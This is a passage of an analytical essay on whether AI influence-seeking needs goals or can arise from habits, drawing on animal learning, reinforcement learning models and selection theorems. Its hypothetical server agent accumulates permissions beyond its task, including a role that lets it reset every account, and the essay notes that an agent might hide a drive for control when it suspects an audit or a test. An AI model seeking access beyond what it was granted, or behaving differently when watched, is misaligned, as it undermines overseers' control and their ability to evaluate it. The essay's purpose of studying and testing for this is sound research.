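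A cue can also mislead by being too strong. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. The giant egg is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural one. Chocolate has a similar effect on people. Among the eggs an oystercatcher might find in its nest, preferring the larger one does little harm, so there was no selection for an upper limit.

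The usual example of a rigid habit, however, is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, and comes out to drag the cricket in. In the popular story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside. The wasp puts the cricket back at the entrance and goes in again, forty times, without ever pulling it straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous.

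*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the wasp story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also found that wasps in a second colony of the same species dragged the cricket in after two or three trials, but later versions of the story left this out. Other observers saw a wasp change its behaviour after four to seven trials, and another kind of digger wasp stopped repeating the routine after at most twenty.

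In the most careful test, in 1985, Jane Brockmann studied 31 wasps and moved their prey up to 15 times. Twelve wasps repeated the routine every time, ten broke out of it, five gave up searching, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards without repositioning it first. Keijzer also describes a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar kept sliding away. After six failures, the wasp gripped the caterpillar in the middle and held it in place with its legs while turning round.

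The wasp's behavior is therefore poor evidence that habits are narrow. It isn't evidence of a goal either, since a step might drop out of a routine after enough repetitions.

### How far a rule extends

A rule extends as far as its cue keeps its relation to success. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the situations a system meets are real openings. Its rule fires in a fraction $h$ of these, with an average gain of $g$, and in a fraction $f$ of all other situations, with an average loss of $\ell$. The rule then gains influence on balance if

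$$q\,h\,g > (1-q)\,f\,\ell$$

For example, suppose one situation in ten is an opening, the rule catches 80% of openings, and each catch gains 1 while each misfire loses 1. If the rule misfires in 5% of other situations, it gains 0.08 and loses 0.045 per situation on average. If it misfires in 20% of them, the loss rises to 0.18 and the rule does more harm than good, even though it still catches as many openings. Something similar happened to the mayflies when people built roads.

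Distance from training doesn't appear in the inequality. The bacterium's rule still works in an unfamiliar gradient, whereas the insect's rule fails on an asphalt road because the road polarises light as water does. The weaker coverage claim may still be right on average, since $h$ and $f$ are likely to change as the world does. But some cues stay reliable across more environments than others. A chemical spreads out from its source in much the same way everywhere, so a rising concentration usually leads towards the source. Polarised light indicated water only because there were few other smooth, dark surfaces.

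Suppose the server agent has learned the rule "accept whatever widens access". Wider access reliably brings more influence, because permissions determine what an account can do. The agent's way of recognising wider access is less reliable. It might respond to certain words and boxes, or it might work out what a permission allows.

- **A new instance of a familiar cue.** Either version can handle another supplier's form, although the version that depends on wording may fail if the form uses unusual terms.
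- **Familiar steps in a new combination.** The rule can handle these if each step widens access by itself. An agent that accepts one permission on Monday and another on Tuesday may end up with a powerful combination that nothing in it planned.
- **An unfamiliar way to gain influence.** An agent that responds to words is likely to overlook the role of recovery contact, whereas one that works out what the role allows would accept it.
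- **A loss before the gain.** If the agent must first give up access to gain more later, the rule points the wrong way. With the migration that causes outages, the rule favours accepting, but the habit of keeping the servers running opposes it, and the stronger habit prevails.

An agent following this rule would also be easy to trap. An administrator could create a decoy account that appears to have sweeping rights but only raises an alarm. Like the oystercatcher with the giant egg, the agent would respond most strongly to the least realistic option. Real attackers fall for decoys too, but an attacker who plans can ask why anyone would leave such an account accessible.

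### Is a broad rule already a goal?

Someone who thinks new openings require a goal could reply that a rule as broad as this is a goal in a thin sense. People already talk this way about bacteria. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, notes that biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions to achieve good things, but model it as a simple dynamical system with some feedback loops. He wants a way to get from such models to goals, and says nobody has one yet. On the thin view, the bacterium has the goal of reaching sugar because it keeps getting there from different starting points, and the server agent has the goal of access for the same reason.

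If a "goal" of influence needs only the machinery a bacterium has, an agent's lack of planning for influence is no longer a reason to expect it to pursue only familiar opportunities. The word "goal" would also cover agents that behave very differently. An agent with only the rule will keep taking decoys until something retrains it, and will miss any route that begins with a loss. An agent that represents control as an outcome, and has an accurate world model, can change its methods when a cue stops working and can accept a loss to gain more later.

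The reply is stronger against the agent that works out what each permission allows. If that agent predicts what it could do after accepting and after declining, and accepts because accepting would let it do more, it is ranking actions by their predicted effect on its own access. That is a goal-like representation in the strict sense, even if the agent never looks more than one step ahead. But the agent might instead have learned to recognise a broad class of offers, including ones described in unfamiliar terms, and to accept anything in that class without comparing outcomes. Both agents would accept the role of recovery contact, but if accepting a permission began to reduce their access and they could foresee this, only the agent that compares outcomes would decline.

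## How can a habit be told apart from a goal?

A system that acts to bring about an outcome should change its behavior when it learns something new about that outcome, without further practice, while a habit should continue until more training changes it. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used this difference to test whether a rat presses a lever to get food or only because pressing was rewarded in the past.

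### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the two foods, away from the lever. They did this by pairing eating the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. The experimental group came to dislike the food they had earned by pressing, and the control group came to dislike the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing delivered nothing.

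The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less. The dispenser had to be empty during the test because, if food had arrived, a rat could have learned then that pressing now brought something nasty, and even a pure habit would have weakened. Without food, the aversion could affect pressing only through what the rat already knew about the result of pressing. The control group shows that illness, or an aversion to just any food, was not enough to explain the drop. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

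The result bears on an old dispute about what animals learn from reward. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, and that the reward itself is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that the animal learns which outcome an action leads to. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that Tolman's account predicts behaviour will change if the outcome's value changes, and also if the action stops producing the outcome. Adams and Dickinson's rats behaved as Tolman's account predicts. But the way reward training strengthens an AI system's actions is much closer to Thorndike's account.

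### When actions become habits

With more training, rats often behave as Thorndike expected. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) summarise experiments in which devaluation reduced lever pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stayed sensitive to devaluation however long they trained, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex were insensitive even after moderate training. The two kinds of control therefore depend on different parts of the brain, and either can take over when the other is missing.

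Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded lever presses can be enough to form a habit in one common procedure. In another, where rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, they were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054. The predictability of the food seems to explain the difference. Rats that could earn food in every tone formed a habit, but rats that earned it in only half the tones did not, even with the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they can count on the reward. This explanation is incomplete, because rats formed a habit under either schedule when the cue was the lever sliding into the box.

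Some results don't fit a simple progression from goal to habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats working for alcohol remained sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive after two or eight sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31. Two sessions are hardly enough to ingrain a habit, so insensitivity to devaluation is not by itself evidence of one.

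Habits have been even harder to produce in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing keys for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, whereas people who had trained for one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, two of them with Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practiced each signal 33 times were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal they no longer needed than students who had practiced each signal twice. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which the researchers changed whether pressing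 a key helped to earn the reward, rather than what the reward was worth, and found no sign of habit.

Some apparent habits may be goals that the researchers overlooked. A person who is full may still want to earn a snack for later, or may press keys out of boredom. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) used money instead of snacks, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Among 107 participants, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most people adjusted well. Those who adjusted least tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. The researchers also reanalysed two earlier snack experiments and again found that people changed their behaviour less when the devaluation had worked less well.

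A related problem arose when Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. After the sugar water was paired with illness once, the rats did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, only rats that had tasted the sugar water again did less of the first action. Apparently, the rats' aversion did not affect the first action until they had experienced how nasty the drink had become.

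The test is therefore better at identifying goals than habits. If a subject stops working for one particular outcome as soon as that outcome loses its value, and has had no chance to relearn, then knowledge of the outcome was guiding it. If the subject carries on, it may be acting from habit, but it may also still want the outcome, want something else, or not have connected the loss of value with the action.

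One finding does support the weaker coverage claim, that habits fit less well as situations become less familiar. Bouton reports that habits depend more on context than goal-directed actions do, so moving a rat to a different box weakens its habits. But changing the context, or delivering an unexpected reward, can also restore goal-directed control, which habit learning suppresses but doesn't erase. So a developer who correctly identifies an AI agent's behaviour in training as habitual can't conclude that the agent lacks goal-directed control.

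### Learning a maze before there is a reason to

Tolman's best-known experiments changed what rats knew in two different ways. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats explore a maze without food for ten days. They added food on the eleventh day, and by the next day the rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had learned the layout without showing it. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and opened 18 new paths. About a third of the rats chose the path that pointed almost directly at the food's location, far more than chose any other path. But a lamp near the food might have guided them, which weakens the evidence that they used a mental map.

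The first experiment kept the same maze but changed its contents, while the second changed the routes and left the food where it was. Adapting to either change looks like a sign of planning, but an agent can adapt to new contents without being able to adapt to new routes.

### Stored values and planning

Daw and colleagues explain habits and goal-directed actions as two ways of estimating the same quantity, the total reward an agent can expect after an action. In a simple version,

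$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s') + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, $R(s')$ is the reward there, and the last term is the most reward the agent can expect afterwards. A planner stores $T$ and $R$, which together are a world model, and computes the right-hand side when it has to choose. The other kind of agent stores only $Q$, a single number for each action in each situation. After each action, it moves the number for that action a little towards the reward it received plus the stored value of the situation it reached.

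A stored value doesn't record what the reward was. If pressing a lever has a stored value of 1, an aversion to the sucrose pellets it delivers can't lower that value until the rat presses the lever and gets one. A planner predicts that pressing will deliver a pellet and uses the pellet's current value, so its estimate for pressing falls as soon as the rat develops the aversion.

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses either planning or stored values, depending on which gives the less uncertain estimate. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but each extra step of prediction adds error. Stored values take longer to become accurate, but are then reliable and take little computation to look up. In their simulations, planning controlled behaviour early in training, and stored values later controlled the lever press. Planning continued to control entry to the food tray, which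 is one step closer to the reward. It also continued to control the lever press when the simulated animal had two actions that earned different foods, because its experience was divided between them. Experiments with rats had found the same pattern, although the evidence about the food tray was less convincing.

On this account, an animal's habit system and its goal-directed system both estimate how to get reward. They disagree only when the world has changed since the animal learned the stored values its habits rely on.

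### The successor representation

A third kind of agent stores something in between. For each action, it keeps a count of how often it expects to visit each later situation, and it stores the rewards separately. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* traces this idea, called the successor representation, to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. An action's value is then a simple sum:

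$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

where $M(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to $s'$, usually with later visits counting for less. The agent learns $M$ by experience, much as the habitual agent learns $Q$. It never has to search through possible futures, because it has already added them up. But the sums reflect how it behaved while it was learning them, so they go out of date if the routes change or if a different later choice becomes best.

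An example shows the difference. Going left from the start leads to A, which is worth 10, and going right leads to B, which is worth 2. All three agents learn this thoroughly and go left.

In Test 1, the agent is placed at A, without having come from the start, and learns that A is now worth 0. Back at the start, the agent with stored values still has a value of 10 for going left, so it goes left. The agent with a successor representation still predicts one visit to A after going left, but it multiplies that visit by the new reward of 0, so it goes right. The planner also goes right.

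In Test 2, A is worth 10 again. While at B, the agent discovers that B now leads to C, worth 20. Going right would therefore earn 2 + 20 = 22. Only the planner combines the familiar step from the start to B with the new step from B to C.

| Value of left and right at the start | Stored values | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 10 and 2: left | 10 and 2: left | 10 and 2: left |
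| Test 1: A is now worth 0 | 10 and 2: left | 0 and 2: **right** | 0 and 2: **right** |
| Test 2: B now leads to C | 10 and 2: left | 10 and 2: left | 10 and 22: **right** |

The two agents that fail Test 2 may have learned what to do at B, and they go on to C if someone puts them there. But their estimated value of going right from the start is out of date, and they normally have to go right themselves to update it. If each visit closes a tenth of the gap between the old estimate and the new one, the estimated value of going right rises from 2 to just over 10 on the fifth visit. Left looks better until then, so those five visits have to come from chance or deliberate exploration.

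An agent could pass Test 2 without planning at the moment of choice. Between tasks, it might rehearse remembered steps and update its stored values as if it had taken them again. If it rehearsed the step from the start to B after learning about C, it could go right on its next attempt. It would still be using stored knowledge of which situation follows which. So passing Test 2 is evidence that an agent combines separate pieces of knowledge about the world, but not always evidence of when it does so.

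People fall between the agents in the table. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a suitable experiment. Participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then start from the second picture of each sequence and find that either the rewards or the third pictures have been swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening pictures, which they haven't seen since the change. Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences. People relying only on stored values could not have adjusted to either change, and perfect planners would have adjusted equally well to both. The results fit a mixture of planning and a successor representation.

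This weakens a common reading of the animal experiments. Devaluation and Tolman's experiment with food appearing in the maze are both versions of Test 1, and a rat with a successor representation could pass both without planning. Only the shortcut experiment resembles Test 2, and its result is the easiest to explain without planning.

It also shows that having a goal and being able to plan are different things. The agent with the successor representation has an internal state that stands for A, and it rates going left by whether it expects to reach A, which makes the representation goal-like. But it misses the better outcome in Test 2 because its predictions are out of date.

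### A new opening as a version of Test 2

Suppose the server agent from the earlier examples has found that small administrative duties are worth very little. It then reads in a release note that one of these duties, acting as recovery contact (B), now includes the power to reset every other account (C). An agent that relies on the old value of such duties will turn this one down, while an agent that connects the two facts might take it.

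The comparison separates habit from goal less clearly in a language model than in a maze agent. The maze agents treat each situation as a separate label, whereas a language model responds to all the text in its context. If the release note is still in the context when the offer arrives, the model may accept just because that is the typical reply, without comparing consequences.

A tester can make this explanation less likely by changing the consequences of the choice while keeping the wording almost the same. In one version of the note, the recovery contact gains the power to reset accounts. In the other, that power passes from the recovery contact to everyone else. An agent that responds to the general topic will treat both offers alike, unlike one that works out the consequences. Researchers have run belief-change tests of this general kind on language models, and have also looked for planning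 directly inside trained networks. A large enough set of learned responses could still imitate planning on any fixed list of questions, so the evidence is stronger when the chain from choice to consequence is longer and less like anything in the training text.

### Goals combine with new knowledge

Test 2 is close to what some researchers mean by a goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe goals as representations with two main properties. First, goals guide behaviour by a principle of rationality, which means they direct an agent towards actions likely to achieve the goal and away from actions unlikely to achieve it. Second, they are compositional, which means they combine systematically with other goals and with knowledge about the world. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and then learns that stretching prevents it will start to stretch, without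 needing a reward for stretching.

Abel and Ho also explain why combining behaviours is no substitute for combining goals. A rat might know the best path to a large piece of cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best path by way of a small pink one. If it wants all three, averaging the two paths may take it down the middle to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To find a good route, it has to combine the goals first and then plan.

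The local habits that make up a kludge can add up to something useful when each step helps by itself, as when an agent accepts one permission after another. They are much less reliable when the value of one step depends on which other steps the agent takes.

But the two properties don't settle whether taking a new opening always requires a goal. Abel and Ho say they don't intend the properties as necessary and sufficient conditions. The bacteria that climb unfamiliar gradients find food without combining a goal with any new fact. If a goal is defined as whatever combines with new knowledge to guide action, every agent that passes Test 2 by using new knowledge this way has a goal by definition, but the definition doesn't specify what that goal is about.

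### Planning towards what?

In the maze, the experimenter declared that C was worth 20. But a tester who sees the server agent accept the role of recovery contact doesn't know why the agent valued the power to reset accounts. It may want control for its own sake, or it may want to keep the servers running, finish its current task, please the administrator or keep someone else from making a mistake. An agent with any of these aims can pass Test 2, so passing shows that the agent combined the new fact with an existing aim, but not that the aim was influence.

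A tester could use the idea of devaluation to remove the other reasons for wanting control one at a time. For example, the tester could convince the agent that another team now keeps the servers running whatever the agent does. Broad access would still bring control, but it would no longer help the servers. The tester could then present two choices: the usual form with its box for broad access, and a dull duty that, according to a new notice, carries far-reaching control.

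| What drives the agent | Usual form | Dull duty that now brings control |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of control | Asks for access | Takes the duty |
| A goal of running servers | Leaves the box empty | Declines the duty |
| A habit of ticking the box | Asks for access | Declines the duty |

Together, the two choices separate all three agents, provided that the agents understand and believe what they are told. Both are needed because the agent with the habit gives the same answer on the form as the agent with the goal of control, and the same answer to the duty as the agent with the goal of running servers.

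That proviso is hard to meet, as the human experiments showed. An agent that doubts the other team's competence still has a reason to want access, just as people who liked the devalued outcome still had a reason to press the key. An agent may also have a goal that the tester never thought to remove. And an agent that wants control might decline the duty because it expects an audit or suspects a test. The results in the table are therefore only evidence about an agent's goals, and that evidence is stronger if the same pattern appears across many duties and cover stories.

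Some agents might also belong to none of the three rows. Daw and colleagues note that artificial systems commonly plan a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for everything after that. Animals may do something similar. They can learn a new response to obtain a signal that used to accompany food, even after the food has lost its value. The signal seems to have a stored value of its own, which doesn't depend on the food's current value.

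Suppose the server agent has stored a high value for having access, because training runs with broad access ended well. When it reads the release note, it predicts that the role of recovery contact leads to access, looks up the stored value and accepts the role. It still does this after learning that access no longer helps the servers. Its answers on both the form and the duty match those of the agent whose goal is control.

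On the strict definition, this agent has a goal-like representation of influence, because an internal state stands for access and ranks actions by whether they lead to it. The objector is right that its influence-seeking is not goal-free. But the agent acquired that representation through the same coincidence that could have produced a habit of ticking boxes. The only difference is that training attached the value to an outcome instead of an action.

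## What do selection theorems prove about what a capable agent must contain?

Researchers use devaluation tests and mazes to examine one agent at a time. A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the structure that every agent must have, or tends to have, if it succeeds well enough in some class of environments. Such a theorem could in principle settle whether influence-seeking without goals extends to new opportunities. If any system that can exploit many kinds of opportunity had to contain a goal-like representation of influence, the objector would be right.

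### Good regulators and internal models

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that nothing can control a system well without modelling it. Engineers often built models of the systems they wanted to control, such as the traffic around an airport, but nobody had shown that the models were necessary. Conant and Ashby expected a proof to apply to brains too.

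In their set-up, a system is in some state, the regulator takes an action, and the two together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

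Suppose a regulator's actions in one state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common overall, so it isn't optimal. The actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of them and drop the rest without raising the entropy. The result is a rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

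This is a very weak sense of "model", because the rule can assign the same action to every state. A regulator that shuts down a company's servers regardless of load produces a constant outcome, so by this definition it is optimal and its rule counts as a model of the load. Richens, Abel and colleagues raise this objection to constant rules in *General agents contain world models*. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is more complex than necessary, so they proved less than they claimed in their title.

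Control theorists took up the idea as the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham set out in 1976. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes the principle as a guide to a class of results that give sufficient conditions for a controller to contain a model of its environment in certain regulation problems. The bacterium's running total, which cancels a constant disturbance, is a simple case. To cancel a steady vibration, a controller must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency. "Model" means more here than it does for Conant and Ashby, but the model covers only the disturbance, and the results hold only under restrictive conditions.

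*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) avoids the strong assumptions by changing what counts as having a model. In its theorem, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently describe it as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them. Every successful regulator then has a model, even a doorstop, which an observer can describe as always believing that the door is in an acceptable position. The doorstop has only one internal state, so this "belief" can't change with events. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the models in their theorem are trivial. A theorem that requires only success at one fixed task also covers doorstops, so a more substantial result has to require more of the agent.

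### Why coherence theorems don't reveal goals

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme on what kinds of agent different selection processes favour. The process might be evolution, machine-learning training or the need to make a profit. Wentworth wants to know what parts the favoured agents have, how the parts interact and how they relate to the physical system underneath. One of the programme's open questions is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal architecture. The objector assumes that it does, or something close to it.

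The best-known results are coherence theorems. Suppose an agent will pay £1 to swap an apple for a pear, £1 to swap the pear for a plum, and £1 to swap the plum for the apple. It can end up with the apple it started with and £3 less. Coherence theorems show that an agent that avoids losses of this kind behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

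The theorems rest on substantial assumptions. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a plain-language account of Wentworth's programme, lists them for a simple case. The environment selects agents for how much they have of some measurable, interchangeable resource. Every action is a bet that may use up some of the resource now and return some later, depending on the state of the world. Some things in real environments, like money, resemble this resource, but biological fitness is only a useful label for many different physical events.

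Even where the assumptions hold, the conclusion is only about behaviour. Wentworth says the utility function and the probabilities relate to the agent's actual workings "via behavioral equivalence", so an agent acting from habit can satisfy the condition. For example, the server agent that ticks every box for broad access behaves exactly like an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to a ticked box and 0 to an empty one. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign a utility function and beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. Being able to fit a utility function to an agent from outside is therefore not evidence that the agent has an internal state that represents an outcome and ranks actions.

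Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, adds in a comment on Wentworth's post that coherence arguments need a further assumption, for example that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Without such an assumption, an observer can't tell a mistake from a preference. The agent that paid £3 to get its apple back might have enjoyed the swapping, just as some people enjoy a train ride that brings them back to the station where they started.

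Wentworth also notes that an agent with internal state can avoid such losses without a single utility function. It may behave like a committee whose members each have their own utility function. For example, an agent with one drive for speed and another for low cost might refuse to swap a fast server for a cheap one, and also refuse the reverse, so nobody could drain its money through a cycle of swaps. A kludge of local drives could therefore meet a standard of coherence that people often associate with one overall goal.

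### Recovering a world model from choices

More recent theorems show what an agent must know if it succeeds at many tasks. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, builds on this result but keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal.

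The environment has a finite number of states, and $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent is goal-conditioned, which means that it is given a goal and its policy chooses each action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. Its depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

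The theorem assumes competence but doesn't assume that the agent is rational, has beliefs or was trained in any particular way. The agent's failure rate, $\delta$, is measured relative to the best possible policy. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent's probability of achieving each goal up to depth $n$ is at least 90% of the highest probability any policy could reach. For a goal that the best policy would achieve half the time, the agent must therefore succeed at least 45% of the time.

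Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often restarting a frozen server fixes it. The agent can satisfy the goal by pressing a green button and then restarting a frozen server ten times, with at most $k$ restarts working, or by pressing a red button and doing the same with more than $k$ working. It can't control whether a restart works, so its best choice is the button for the more likely result. If restarts work 30% of the time, the probabilities are as follows.

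| $k$ | At most $k$ restarts work | More than $k$ restarts work | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

The agent switches from red to green when $k$ reaches 3, which gives an estimate of 3 out of 10, or 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point. At $k = 2$, for instance, pressing green would give it only 62% of the best possible chance, short of the 90% it needs. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices alone.

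Ten restarts can't separate a true rate of 30% from one of 33%, because the agent would switch at $k = 3$ in both cases. More restarts give a finer estimate, but they also require the agent to handle longer goals. Each restart adds two sub-goals, one for reaching a frozen server and restarting it and one for the result. With the button press, $N$ restarts need a depth of $2N + 1$. The error in the estimated probability $\hat{P}$ is then at most

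$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the largest possible error is about 0.105 at a depth of 51 (25 restarts) and 0.053 at a depth of 201 (100 restarts). Halving the error takes about four times the depth. Even an unreliable agent must carry an accurate model if its goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the largest possible error falls to 0.053 at a depth of 1,801.

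Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of several experience levels, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. The agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment is good evidence that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but it isn't evidence that agents trained without a model will develop one.

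### What an agent can do without

A second theorem in the paper exempts myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If two buttons always have the same chance of opening a door, pressing either is optimal whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so the agent's choices don't reveal it. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract any information about the probabilities from an optimal myopic agent's choices.

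The theorem doesn't imply that an agent with a habit such as "accept whatever widens access" has a world model, however many permissions the agent accumulates. But a system that reliably handled long and varied opportunities that begin with a loss would not be myopic.

The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. Suppose an action has an unusual result once in 200 attempts, and the agent faces either-or goals with 100 attempts. The probability that the result never occurs in those attempts is about 0.61, so the agent's best choices are exactly those of an agent that considers the result impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited goals or imperfect success need not learn about every unlikely transition. Chances to gain a great deal of influence may well be among these transitions, because a permission may work as intended 199 times and turn out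 to allow much more only on the 200th.

The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent uses its knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent plans with it. In theory, an agent could contain an enormous table with the right response to every goal and history. Someone could recover the probabilities from the table by asking about the restarts, but nothing in the agent would predict the result of a restart and compare it with an alternative.

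Such a table would be impractical. Even the small experimental environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, so testing each with 100 values of $k$ would take about 200,000 goals. Any real agent that competent presumably uses something more compact to produce its responses. But this is a claim about inductive bias and needs separate evidence.

### Bets and hidden facts

Real agents often act partly at random, succeed on average rather than on every goal, and see only part of their situation. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the results to such agents by reducing prediction to bets. Suppose that an event has probability $p$, and let $m$ be the distance between $p$ and one half. If the agent backs the less likely side with probability $w$, then its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is

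$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For an event with a probability of 0.8, $m$ is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75. An agent whose average regret on bets like this is 0.03 can back the wrong side at most 4% of the time. For an event with a probability of 0.51, an agent that always backs the wrong side still achieves about 96% of the best success rate, so low regret is weak evidence that the agent can predict the event. Nayebi uses this relation to show that an agent with low average regret on the either-or goals must also contain an approximate model of a fully observed environment.

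When some facts are hidden from the agent, a simple bet may show only whether the agent's information makes an event more or less likely than not. An agent would bet the same way on an event with a probability of 0.6 as on one with a probability of 0.9. Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance shows where the agent switches from one to the other, which reveals the probability. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar{\delta}$, the average squared error is at most $2\bar{\delta} + 1/(4K^2)$. Ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01 give a bound of 0.0225, or a typical error of up to 0.15.

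An agent may also need to remember things it can no longer see. Suppose the server agent sees the same login page on two mornings, but earlier messages make a request 80% likely to succeed on one morning and 80% likely to fail on the other. If the agent's memory is identical on both mornings, it must bet the same way, or with the same odds, on both, so its average regret can't be lower than 0.375. An agent that does much better must have remembered something from the messages.

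Nayebi calls the necessity in these theorems "task-relative", meaning that an agent needs to keep only the distinctions that affect its success at the tasks. If most of the tests are close to coin flips, or if one answer is nearly always right, a constant rule can score well and the old problem with the Good Regulator theorem returns. The server agent might succeed at thousands of maintenance tasks without representing who approves requests when the administrator is away, if none of those tasks depended on it.

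*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about agents that work under several hidden conditions. Suppose two conditions require different actions at the same place, and every good policy is likely to pass through that place. Any agent that does nearly as well as possible under both conditions must then have a different memory state in each when it arrives there. The agent need not remember differences between the conditions that never change the best action.

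Yamin and colleagues illustrated this with a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent had to reach either the upper or the lower end, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls were swapped without warning. An agent without memory reached the right end only 19% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded 75–88% of the time, and a memoryless agent that was told whether the controls were swapped always succeeded. One kind of agent with memory did no better than 78% even when told, so some of the failures among agents with memory probably came from difficulty in training.

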